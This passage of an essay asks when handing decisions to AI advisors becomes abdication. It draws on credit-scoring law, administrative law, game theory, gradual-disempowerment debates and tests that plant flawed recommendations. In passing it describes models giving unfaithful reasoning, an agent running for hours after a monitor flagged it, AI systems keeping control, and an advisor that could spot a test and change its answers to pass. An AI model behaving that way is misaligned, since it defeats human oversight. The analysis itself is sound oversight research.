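The head of government has a better excuse for haste than Trans Union's directors did, because she faces a real emergency. The judges stressed that the directors had no emergency to justify theirs. But she and her ministers had plenty of time before the crisis to find out what the advisor's estimates rest on, and the emergency doesn't excuse them if they never asked.

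### A credit score that counts as the decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The obvious way to avoid the article is to have a human sign the decision.

A German woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. If that was right, Article 22 applied to neither SCHUFA nor the lender, because SCHUFA's automatic calculation wasn't a decision and the lender's refusal wasn't automatic.

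In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with an inadequate score. The judges also wanted to close a gap in people's protection that arises because a lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

The Court of Justice gave weight to the pattern of past decisions, which Kagan had dismissed, but they were deciding different questions. Kagan had to decide whether the FCC had kept its power. The Court of Justice had to decide who owed a borrower an explanation, and it could do so without deciding whether the banks had abdicated. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may have tested the scores against years of loan defaults and chosen its cut-off carefully. Its refusals would then be its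 own policy, but the applicant would still deserve to know how SCHUFA had scored her.

The court didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities helps a little. Under it, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and the review is more than a token gesture. Amsterdam's appeal court took a similar approach in an April 2023 ruling on a case brought by drivers who said Uber's software had removed them from the platform for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found it hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

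In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. A company could rely on the exception for decisions necessary to a contract even if a human could have made them. The change takes effect only if the European Parliament and national governments agree. It would keep the word "solely", so it wouldn't by itself undo the SCHUFA ruling. Britain has gone further with its own version of the article. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

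### Borrowing the rules for expert agencies

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that people who want AI systems to help govern AI should borrow from administrative law, the law that controls government agencies. Legislators and judges know less than an agency does about its subject, and the agency may come to pursue goals other than those it was created for. People who rely on AI systems have much the same two problems.

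Caputo advises delegating for limited purposes and keeping some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, largely under human control. The public should have a chance to comment before a rule takes effect. The most useful suggestion is that people who can't check an analysis should check the procedure instead. American judges can ask whether an agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence even when they can't tell whether it reached the right answer.

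In a 1983 ruling that Caputo cites, the US Supreme Court reviewed a road safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had dropped the rule because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The justices were not experts on car safety, but they could see that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, so they sent the decision back. A head of government could check an AI advisor's report in a similar way in minutes. She might notice, for example, that it leaves out the option of telephoning her counterpart.

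Checking the reasons themselves would be harder. An agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it acted on, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later. When Boston Consulting Group staff questioned GPT-4's recommendations, it produced new arguments for them, whether or not the recommendations were right. Caputo hopes that researchers who study the inside of AI models, or monitor their written reasoning, will learn more about why a system acted than anyone can learn about why a human agency did. They might, but written reasoning can mislead. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always the first option. The models then leaned towards the first option on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it.

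Another part of administrative law applies more easily to AI advisors. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes that give them power. Caputo describes this as a judgment that agencies had too much autonomy. Likewise, an AI advisor shouldn't decide whether closing a strait counts as a "precaution" under its mandate. The FCC's private company has to ask the agency in such cases, and a government could require its advisor to ask too.

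One of Caputo's examples shows why the choice of legal test matters. An AI company has to decide how capable a system must be before it gets a full safety evaluation. Caputo would let an AI system research and propose the threshold, but thinks an accountable human might still need to accept or reject it. Suppose the system proposes forty thresholds over several years and the responsible manager accepts them all. Kagan would be satisfied because the manager could have refused. Willis would ask whether she had a policy of accepting whatever the system proposed. Delaware's judges would ask what she had read, and the Court of Justice might treat the system's proposals as the decisions. Caputo's rules on delegation come from American constitutional law, which is the most lenient of the four on this point and would let a manager serve as the accountable human even if she never read anything.

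Administrative law also depends on people who sue. An agency explains itself carefully because it expects a hostile lawyer to read the explanation, and a judge who finds it inadequate can send the decision back. A company that made its AI systems give reasons, but let no outsider challenge them, would lack the pressure that makes agencies take their explanations seriously. A government at war would have the same problem, because even a judge willing to hear the fishing crews' complaint about the strait would hear it months after the ships had turned back.

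## Whether a delegation forced by competition is still a choice

Legislatures debated for years before they gave central banks control of interest rates, and aviation officials could write the rule on collision warnings when there was no emergency. The trap argument, by contrast, concerns people who delegate because a rival already has. They might understand an AI advisor well enough to give it an informed endorsement and still have had little say in whether to use one.

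### Hard choices and forced choices

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. A patient choosing between painful surgery and a year of physiotherapy faces a hard choice, but both options are acceptable. If she will die without the surgery, she has no acceptable alternative. One of Olsaretti's own examples is a woman who stays in a desert city only because she would die if she tried to leave, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Another woman lives in a city with an electric fence around it and can't leave safely either, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

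Premise 2 of the trap argument is that people who refuse AI analysis lose to rivals who use it. Most companies would still have a choice, though a hard one, since their owners could accept lower profits or sell the business. For a state that expects an invasion, losing is unacceptable. The trap argument works only if premise 2 means an unacceptable loss, because people who could accept losing would still be free to refuse AI analysis.

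A state under competitive pressure to adopt an AI advisor might still do so voluntarily, if it would have wanted one anyway. One test is whether it would keep the advisor if every rival gave theirs up. A government might keep using AI to forecast fuel demand but stop consulting it about war, in which case competition is forcing only the second use.

A forced choice can still be an exercise of agency. Aristotle discussed sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but the sailors decide what to throw, and the ship stays afloat as they intended. A head of government forced by competition to use an AI advisor can still set its priorities, limit what it covers and keep a second team of analysts. She has abdicated only if she also loses control over the terms of its use, and competition may put pressure on those too.

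### When both sides drop human review

Suppose two rival governments have officials review every recommendation from their AI advisors. Review catches some mistakes but takes time. Each government can keep it or drop it, with these payoffs (A's first, then B's):

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop review and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

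Each government can endorse its own decision with full information, since its ministers would still drop review after studying the table. But the two governments have little control over the result they produce together. Suppose both come to care more about keeping people involved, so that keeping review together is worth 3.9 to each of them instead of 3. They still drop it, because 4 is more than 3.9. If agency means making what happens depend on one's goals, they have very little, since a large change in what both want doesn't change the result.

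The example assumes that the time lost to review outweighs the mistakes it prevents. If unreviewed advice often led to disaster, dropping review would hurt whoever did it, and there would be no dilemma. At AI companies, though, waiting for people seems to take up a lot of time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that its Claude sessions are idle about 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input.

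They add that as a company automates more steps, each remaining human step takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a research project has ten stages, and people take ten days over each. Automating one stage with an AI system that finishes it almost instantly cuts the project from 100 days to 90. Once only two human stages are left, automating one of them halves the project from 20 days to 10. The company therefore gains most from removing people when they have little left to do except review.

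In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because both systems need human work. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep workers reasonably content and productive. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as machines could do most jobs more competitively than people.

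Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could hand over control even if most people refused to, because they expect those who resist competitive pressure to lose their place to those who don't. Suppose nine firms out of ten keep human review on principle, and the tenth drops it, grows faster and ends up with most of the market. Most business would then be done without human review, although nine out of ten managers never agreed to that. Voters could try to stop this through the law, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the growing firms to spend some of their money on influencing politicians and public opinion.

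### Whether honest advisors would warn people

AI advisors might themselves help people avoid this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has recommended much the same. Supporters expect that people with honest and capable advisors would ask where a proposed arrangement would lead, and would choose a different one if the answer was that no human would be in control ten years later. Shareholders could vote against the original arrangement, and other people could sue a company that broke the rules. On this view, people wouldn't need to coordinate much, because the wish to keep their own power would be enough.

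This is a good reply if the danger is that people lose control without noticing. It doesn't help much in the payoff example, where both governments can already see what will happen. An honest advisor would tell each of them to drop review, because that is the better move whatever the other side does. Leaders can also ignore good advice or never ask for it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists before he imposed price controls in Venezuela.

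In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit objects that states and companies will have AI representatives too. Someone who sues a large company today probably faces better lawyers than her own, but they are human and she might outwit them. If both sides relied on AI, the company could pay for a far more capable system than hers. Its many AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal advisors would serve people who want different things. Kulveit thinks personal advisors would help somewhat, but people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

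Kulveit admits it isn't clear how much a difference in AI capability would matter when two sides bargain. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate with each other, but had to cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money. The claim that stronger advisors would win is plausible but still mostly a guess.

Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that it is unlikely everyone would lose control. If wages disappeared, people who own capital would still receive income from it, and AI systems could invest it for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also get truthful advice and reach an agreement. According to the essay, it is much more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power.

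That would preserve agency only for those few people. A citizen with no capital and no influence over her government would be as powerless as in Kulveit's scenario, even if the people above her had chosen the arrangement freely.

The same essay also tries to make the best case for the opposite view. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term dangers, and they adopt beliefs that justify how they already use AI. Those who want the truth start fewer AI companies and become a shrinking minority. Most people would then sincerely approve of what was happening, but only because competition had favoured those who approved. Their approval would be poor evidence that they had kept control, for the same reason that an endorsement is poor evidence when an advisor helped to produce it.

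### Keeping up with a rival by copying its strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a condition under which people could compete without losing control. Suppose an AI system with goals of its own could gain influence over the future by investing, building factories and making allies. The assumption is that a group of people with similar resources could have their own AI systems pursue a similar strategy and gain about as much influence, which the people could decide later how to use. If the assumption holds, premise 2 is much less threatening, because people can match their rivals and stay in charge.

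Staying in charge might still put a company at a disadvantage at first. In one worked example, two AI companies are competing and the winner takes everything. Either might be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. One company hands control to its AI systems at once. The other first spends a month trying to make sure its systems will serve the people who own them, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It is still ahead after the delay in a third of cases, so it wins with its people in control in a sixth of cases. If keeping control took no time and was certain to work, it would do so in half of them.

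That is a large loss, but the company suffers it only once. If human control instead reduced a company's strength relative to its rival by 5 per cent every year, a company that started out equal would be less than half as strong as its rival within 14 years. Much of the disagreement about forced delegation is over whether the loss from keeping human control recurs.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, gives a reason to think competition might force people to delegate. An AI system that respects its user's wishes will also respect her mistakes, which a rival's system can exploit. She may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because she doesn't understand it. Wei Dai concludes that respecting human control conflicts with staying competitive in the long run.

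Christiano answers that he means an AI system that pursues what the user wants, not one that follows an order such as "start a car company". She would want something more like making money while staying in control of the company and its profits. The AI system would choose the strategy, drawing on everything its rivals know. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano relies on a narrow idea of the user's wishes when he argues that the system is safe and on a much broader one when he argues that it is competitive. Christiano replies that the narrow versions describe steps in training, and that the finished system would act on what the user would want after reflection.

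The dispute is partly about how broad a mandate has to be. If the head of government gives her advisor narrow instructions, she can judge each step, but she may fall behind her rival. If she gives it an instruction as broad as "keep the country strong and keep me in charge", it can move as fast as her rival's advisor, but she can't follow most of what it does and may not know for years whether it is still working for her. To decide anything important herself, she has to be able to take decisions back later.

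### Getting decisions back

Letting AI systems make decisions for a while is much less serious than permanently losing the power to make them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence, which could happen even while they are safe and prosperous.

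AI systems might also return decisions voluntarily. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives several possible reasons. The systems could conclude that people had handed over control by mistake, for example because they overestimated an outside threat. They could finish a limited task, such as ending an emergency. They could find that going further would require them to become more capable, and that they couldn't make themselves trustworthy at that level. A system might even know that its goals were wrong, and be honest enough to say so and step aside. According to the essay, a return of control is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

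Keeping the institutions seems wise, but an AI system that returns control only when it sees fit is like a friend who keeps a drinker's key until he judges the drinker ready to have it back. The least trustworthy systems would also be the least likely to offer to return control, unless, unusually, they were honest about their own faults.

A commenter on the essay adds that reviewing an AI system's proposals won't keep officials' skills up, because it gives them practice in judging solutions but not in thinking of options, choosing under pressure or carrying the choice through. Their reviews might sound competent long after they had lost the ability to do the work, and nobody would notice as long as the AI systems performed well. Competition makes this worse, because a government that pays people to practise work its AI systems do better is spending money that its rival can save. Kulveit and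 colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills even earlier, once they think a machine will soon take over the task.

Some people would welcome a permanent transfer. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems could become wiser, kinder and faster than people, and should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay accepts that this would disempower humans "in some sense", but compares it to representative democracy, in which voters hand power to politicians. It also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the resources near Earth and AI systems decide what happens further away.

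The comparison with democracy leaves out elections. Voters can remove a politician after a few years, but one of the essay's preferred routes is to give political rights to AI systems, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. Humans would then be too small a minority to reverse the change by voting. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would still be fair if the AI systems had interests that mattered morally, and that denying them a vote would disenfranchise far more beings. That may be right, but it is a reason for humans to share or give up control, and doesn't show that they would keep it. The same goes for the essay's further suggestion that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them.

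The compromise over resources preserves more human agency, because people would still decide what happens around them. But they would depend on the AI systems to respect the boundary, and those systems would control almost everything beyond it.

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand major decisions over to AI systems until they have shown that they aren't scheming, that they will change their values in response to good arguments, and that they can make smaller decisions well, such as running a company. There should also be a period in which people make most of the important decisions in consultation with AI. These are sensible conditions for someone with time to wait. Companies in a race would be tempted to shorten the tests, and the company that shortened them most might gain the lead.

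### Which decisions AI companies still leave to people

AI companies are a useful case because they compete hard and already delegate much of their work to AI. Pistillo and colleagues divide that work into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. People have delegated most of the first two. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company merges. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them.

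According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior staff decide, for example, whether to start an expensive training run, release a model, or relax the oversight of AI systems. But the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while people supervise it and approve the results. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction.

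It is unclear which decisions the companies have committed to keeping. Anthropic has said it is considering whether to require people to review and approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which. Without a commitment, people may be making a decision today only because AI systems can't yet make it well enough. The companies would then have good reason to hand it over as soon as they could, especially if a rival had already done so.

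A list of reserved decisions would settle little if the people responsible just "nod along", as Kokotajlo puts it in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86 per cent of people's choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure doesn't show how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the decisions a company reserves for people, and reporting how many of these proposals are rejected. A company could run this test without revealing its research.

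They also want companies to report how long people take to stop an AI system that misbehaves. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI could still regain control, but an agent working at machine speed can do a great deal in that time. A serious incident might also produce thousands of flags at once. People reviewing 50 flags a week would need almost two years to read 5,000, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

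### Joint limits on the race

In the payoff example, neither government can fix the problem alone, because a government that keeps review while its rival drops it gets only 1. Together, they could agree to a penalty of 1.5 points for dropping review. If its rival kept review, a government would then get 2.5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If its rival dropped review, it would get 0.5 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Both would therefore keep review, and neither would incur the penalty. Both have reason to vote for such a rule, which is a collective version of Ulysses' ropes because it removes an option that each would otherwise use to the other's detriment.

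Two governments might both keep review, even without a penalty for dropping it, if they expect to go on competing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leading states and AI companies are few enough, and meet often enough, to cooperate. Suppose each government keeps review until it finds that the other has dropped it, and then drops it for good. After each round, there is a 60 per cent chance of another. If both keep review, each gets 3 points a round and can expect 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 in total. A government that drops it at the start gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, for an expected total of 7, so it would do better to keep review.

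But if the other side takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gets 4 points twice and can expect 8.2 in total. Cheating is also worthwhile if one round could decide the contest. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that, once AI models help to build their successors, an early advantage could become "a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do in later rounds.

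People inside the industry have asked for joint limits. Pistillo and colleagues mention a July 2026 open statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both are about the speed of AI development, not human review, but a slower race would reduce what a company gains by dropping review. The calls alone don't change companies' incentives. To do that, a limit has to bind every company in the race, and each has to be able to check whether the others are keeping to it.

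That is difficult now because each company chooses what to disclose and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive outside assessment so far, which the research organisation METR carried out at Anthropic. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but that check was dropped partway through. With so little information, rivals could take some time to discover that a company had stopped reviewing its AI systems' work, and in the payoff example a delay of one extra round is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

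## Conditions that separate delegation from abdication, tested on a worked case

Rivals that agree to keep human review still need to know whether the review changes anything, since a government could honour the agreement by employing officers who sign whatever the AI advisor sends them. Five conditions seem to separate a government that has delegated from one that has abdicated:

1. The government itself set the advisor's goal and limits.
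2. It gets information about results that doesn't come only from the advisor.
3. It has a live alternative to following the advisor.
4. It can take the work back at a cost it can bear.
5. It endorsed the arrangement knowing how the advisor works and how it fails, and it renews that endorsement at intervals.

The list is a new synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a set. Each condition comes from a case where people benefited from having it or suffered without it. The British Treasury sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and anyone can look up whether the bank has met it. The Kaiser had no second plan on 1 August 1914. The drinker who hands over his cabinet key can get the key back in a day. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of the software that pushed their aircraft's nose down.

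### Two similar lists

Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five conditions for delegating to AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking travel. Users must authorise the delegation and be able to revoke it. It must have clear limits, such as a cap on spending. Users must be able to reconstruct what the system did and why, and to interrupt, revise or refuse its actions. They must also keep enough practical skill to supervise it. Mateescu argues that oversight alone can't make a delegation legitimate, because it also matters whether users authorised it, limited it and can still judge the results.

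The two lists overlap a good deal but differ about information. Mateescu would look for activity logs, explanations, audit trails and summaries, and an AI system can often produce all of these itself. A ministry that renewed its advisor's mandate every year based on the advisor's own summaries might well satisfy that condition. Requiring some information from a source other than the advisor is stricter, and it matters more for strategy than for travel, because a traveller finds out whether she has a room when she reaches the hotel.

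Mateescu's condition about skill resembles the condition of having a live alternative, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. The German railway officers of 1914 were highly skilled but had no up-to-date eastern timetable. A government with few skilled analysts might still have an alternative if it kept a second supplier's system ready.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is mostly about AI agents that pass tasks to one another. It sets out five requirements. Delegators should keep assessing their delegates, replace them mid-task if necessary, and be able to audit both the work and the result. There should also be markets that can match tasks to agents on a large scale, and safeguards against failures that spread. A network of AI agents could meet all five requirements while pursuing a goal that no human had chosen,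 so the requirements can't replace a mandate.

Two of their detailed proposals would help a government, though. One is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise to split it into smaller tasks until someone can. "Defend the border" fails this test, while "find each aircraft a runway long enough for it" passes. Some questions are hard to split, such as whether the neighbour will take the dispersal as a threat. The other proposal is to let a delegate keep its permissions only while it meets set standards. An endorsement that lapses unless ministers renew it is safer than one that continues until somebody objects, because ending it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

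*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economics of contracts to explain why no mandate can cover everything: people can't list every contingency beforehand, and qualities such as prudence and safety margins are hard to measure. A government therefore needs ways to correct its advisor later, even if it wrote the instructions carefully.

### How much to delegate

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely an AI system's aims must match a person's before she should delegate to it. The paper's answer depends on whether she delegates every possible decision or only a known class of decisions.

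To delegate everything to an agent that shares her goals, she has to trust it totally. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that amount too. If H is her expectation and A is the agent's, then

H[X | A[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. X could be the number of troops at the border, or the payoff from closing the strait. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent with her goals if, and only if, she trusts it in this way.

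Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely states, here called attack and no attack. The advisor estimates the chance of an attack at 80 per cent if one is coming and 10 per cent if not. Dispersing the aircraft is worth 1 if an attack comes and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving them at their bases is worth the reverse. The head of government thinks an attack is as likely as not, so on her own she expects 0 from either choice. If an attack is coming, dispersing the aircraft has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the advisor's estimate, so it disperses them. If not, leaving them has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it leaves them. If she delegates, she gets 1 in either state.

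The example is favourable to the advisor, which sounds unsure but always leans the right way. Suppose another advisor announces a 99 per cent chance of peace whenever it leans that way, but is right only 90 per cent of the time. She can't trust it totally, because its forecasts of peace are overconfident. When it forecasts peace, she can still let it leave the aircraft at their bases if being right gains 1 and being wrong loses 1, since the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But suppose that sending the air-defence crews home would gain 1 in peace and lose 20 in an attack. The advisor would calculate an expected gain of 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79 and send them home, although the expected gain at its actual accuracy is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

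When goals differ as well, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent must prefer one action to another whenever the minister would if she knew exactly what the agent believed and wanted. The proof assumes that both sides calculate expected value perfectly, which neither ministers nor AI systems do. Herrmann and colleagues think the problem is worse with real systems, whose goals are harder to read.

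Delegating a narrow class of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. She thinks rain is as likely as not. Her forecaster is far too cautious, and says 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. Whatever the ticket costs, she does at least as well by letting him decide as by deciding without his forecast. They can still disagree, because at 90 cents he would refuse the ticket even when his forecast of 60 per cent, if she heard it, would tell her that it will win. If she knows how to interpret his forecasts, she would do even better by asking for the forecast and deciding for herself, which favours using AI systems as advisors.

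An agent's different goals can also outweigh the benefit of its better information. In another example, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. With no other information, Alice opens it every time and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one amount that isn't in the box before deciding whether to open it. If he shared Alice's goals, delegating to him would raise her average to 2.33. But he is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4 points or undervalue it by 3, which lowers her average to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

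Herrmann and colleagues point out that a person gains by delegating even to an agent that wants her to do badly, as long as the agent's worst option is better for her than her own best one. That is a good reason to delegate, but the agent's wishes would then determine what she gets. Their results show when delegating benefits her but not whether she keeps control, so a worthwhile delegation can still be an abdication.

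In a longer version of the paper, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trial and error, but add that this works less well as the stakes rise. A government might learn from hundreds of patrol routes that its advisor plans patrols well, and still know little about how good its advice is on closing the strait.

### Two hundred recommendations

Suppose the border crisis drags on for six weeks. The head of government's crisis staff receives 200 recommendations from the AI advisor on patrols, fuel, alert levels and shipping. The officers override 6 of them and approve the other 194. A newspaper that learned they had approved 97 per cent might accuse them of rubber-stamping, but the figure fits two very different situations:

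| | Good advisor, careful officers | Poor advisor, careless officers |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations | 8 (4%) | 60 (30%) |
| Flawed ones the officers catch | 6 (75%) | 6 (10%) |
| Flawed ones the officers approve | 2 | 54 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of approved recommendations that are flawed | 1% | 28% |

The table assumes that the officers never override a sound recommendation. If they rejected six sound ones to look independent, the override rate would again be 3 per cent. Ordering them to override more often wouldn't help, because they could comply without catching any more mistakes. A rate of zero can also be ambiguous, as in Lohmann's model, where the central bank gives way before the government overrules it.

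Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Under that guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Written reasons would be some evidence of assessment, but an officer can write them for a recommendation she has barely read.

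### Planting errors on purpose

A better test is to give the officers recommendations known to be flawed. Suppose a small team outside the crisis staff writes 20 of these in the advisor's style and mixes them in with the real ones. One might send a patrol to a harbour too shallow for its ships. Careful officers would catch about 15, and careless ones about 2. A cutoff of nine would rarely misclassify either group, since careful officers would have less than one chance in a thousand of catching fewer than nine, and careless ones would have even less chance of catching nine or more.

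The result also helps to estimate how many real flaws got through. If the officers catch 75 per cent of planted flaws and have caught 6 real ones, there were probably about 6 / 0.75 = 8 in total, so they approved 2. If they catch 10 per cent, there were about 60, and they approved 54. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist, proposed the same calculation in the early 1970s for estimating how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate of 54 is rough, because officers who catch 2 out of 20 planted flaws might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. They may have approved as few as 13 flawed recommendations or far more than 54, but either way the review is working badly.

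Airports have long run this kind of test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and records how many each screener catches. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work. Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 per cent on average.

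Planted images also make screeners better at the job. People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear, so showing screeners threats more often helps them notice real ones. It also gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. A crisis staff with a good advisor has the same problem, since only 8 of the advisor's 200 recommendations are flawed.

But a planted threat may be easier to spot than a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and by their ratings about a third were unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers conclude that the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, but are still useful for comparing screeners. If the officers caught 75 per cent of planted flaws but only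 30 per cent of real ones, the 6 real flaws they caught would be out of 20, and they would have approved 14 instead of 2.

Organisations could extend the method to AI advice fairly easily. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information. A crisis staff would have to be more careful than most organisations, because if officers approve a planted recommendation, somebody must cancel it before it reaches a ship. Even a cancelled order could cause confusion at the height of a crisis, so most of the planting would be safer in quieter months.

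The officers' time is limited too. At ten minutes each, 200 recommendations take about 33 hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start to approve them by habit. They suggest making review more demanding for critical or uncertain tasks and letting routine ones through easily. If only 20 of the recommendations could do lasting harm, the officers could spend the same 33 hours on those, at 100 minutes each. The government should then measure the catch rate for those 20 separately, because officers who reliably catch errors in fuel deliveries may still miss errors in them.

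The most serious limit on planted errors is that people have to think of them. Anyone with a chart can invent a harbour that is too shallow, but an advisor far more capable than the officers might make mistakes that nobody on the planting team could construct or recognise. For example, it might recommend thirty changes to patrols that are each sensible but together convince the neighbour an attack is coming. Officers could catch all 20 planted errors and still miss a mistake like this. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, since officers who overlook a shallow harbour will probably overlook subtler problems.

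The team could reuse the advisor's past mistakes, but this would limit the test to mistakes that somebody has found. It could also have a second AI system write errors, which might be harder to catch. A good score would then show only that the officers can catch the second system's errors, which may differ from the advisor's.

### The crisis staff under the five conditions

Suppose that last year ministers told the advisor to rank avoiding a war above protecting the air force, and to leave any decision about the strait to the head of government. That mandate is reasonably good on paper, and the staff can check whether the ranking has any effect by giving a copy of the advisor the same evidence with the two priorities reversed. If 70 of the 200 recommendations change, the ranking matters. If none do, either the two goals never conflicted in those six weeks or the advisor ignores the ranking.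 Nobody could run this test on human planners, because they would remember their first answers. However, an advisor that recognised the test could change its answers to pass.

If the ministers had set no goal, the government's control would depend on how well the officers judged each recommendation. Officers who caught 75 per cent of the flaws would keep some control for the government. If they caught only 10 per cent, neither the government's goals nor its judgment would shape much of what happened, which would be abdication even if everything else were in order. A vague goal, such as serving the national interest, falls between a specific goal and none.

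Officers can have more or less information about results. Suppose ships' captains report directly to the officers on about half of the recommendations, and the officers have only the advisor's summaries for the rest. Even if they had only summaries for all of them, the government wouldn't necessarily have abdicated, because an honest advisor might still be following the ministers' ranking. But the government would be relying on luck, and nobody would know to step in if the advisor stopped following the ranking.

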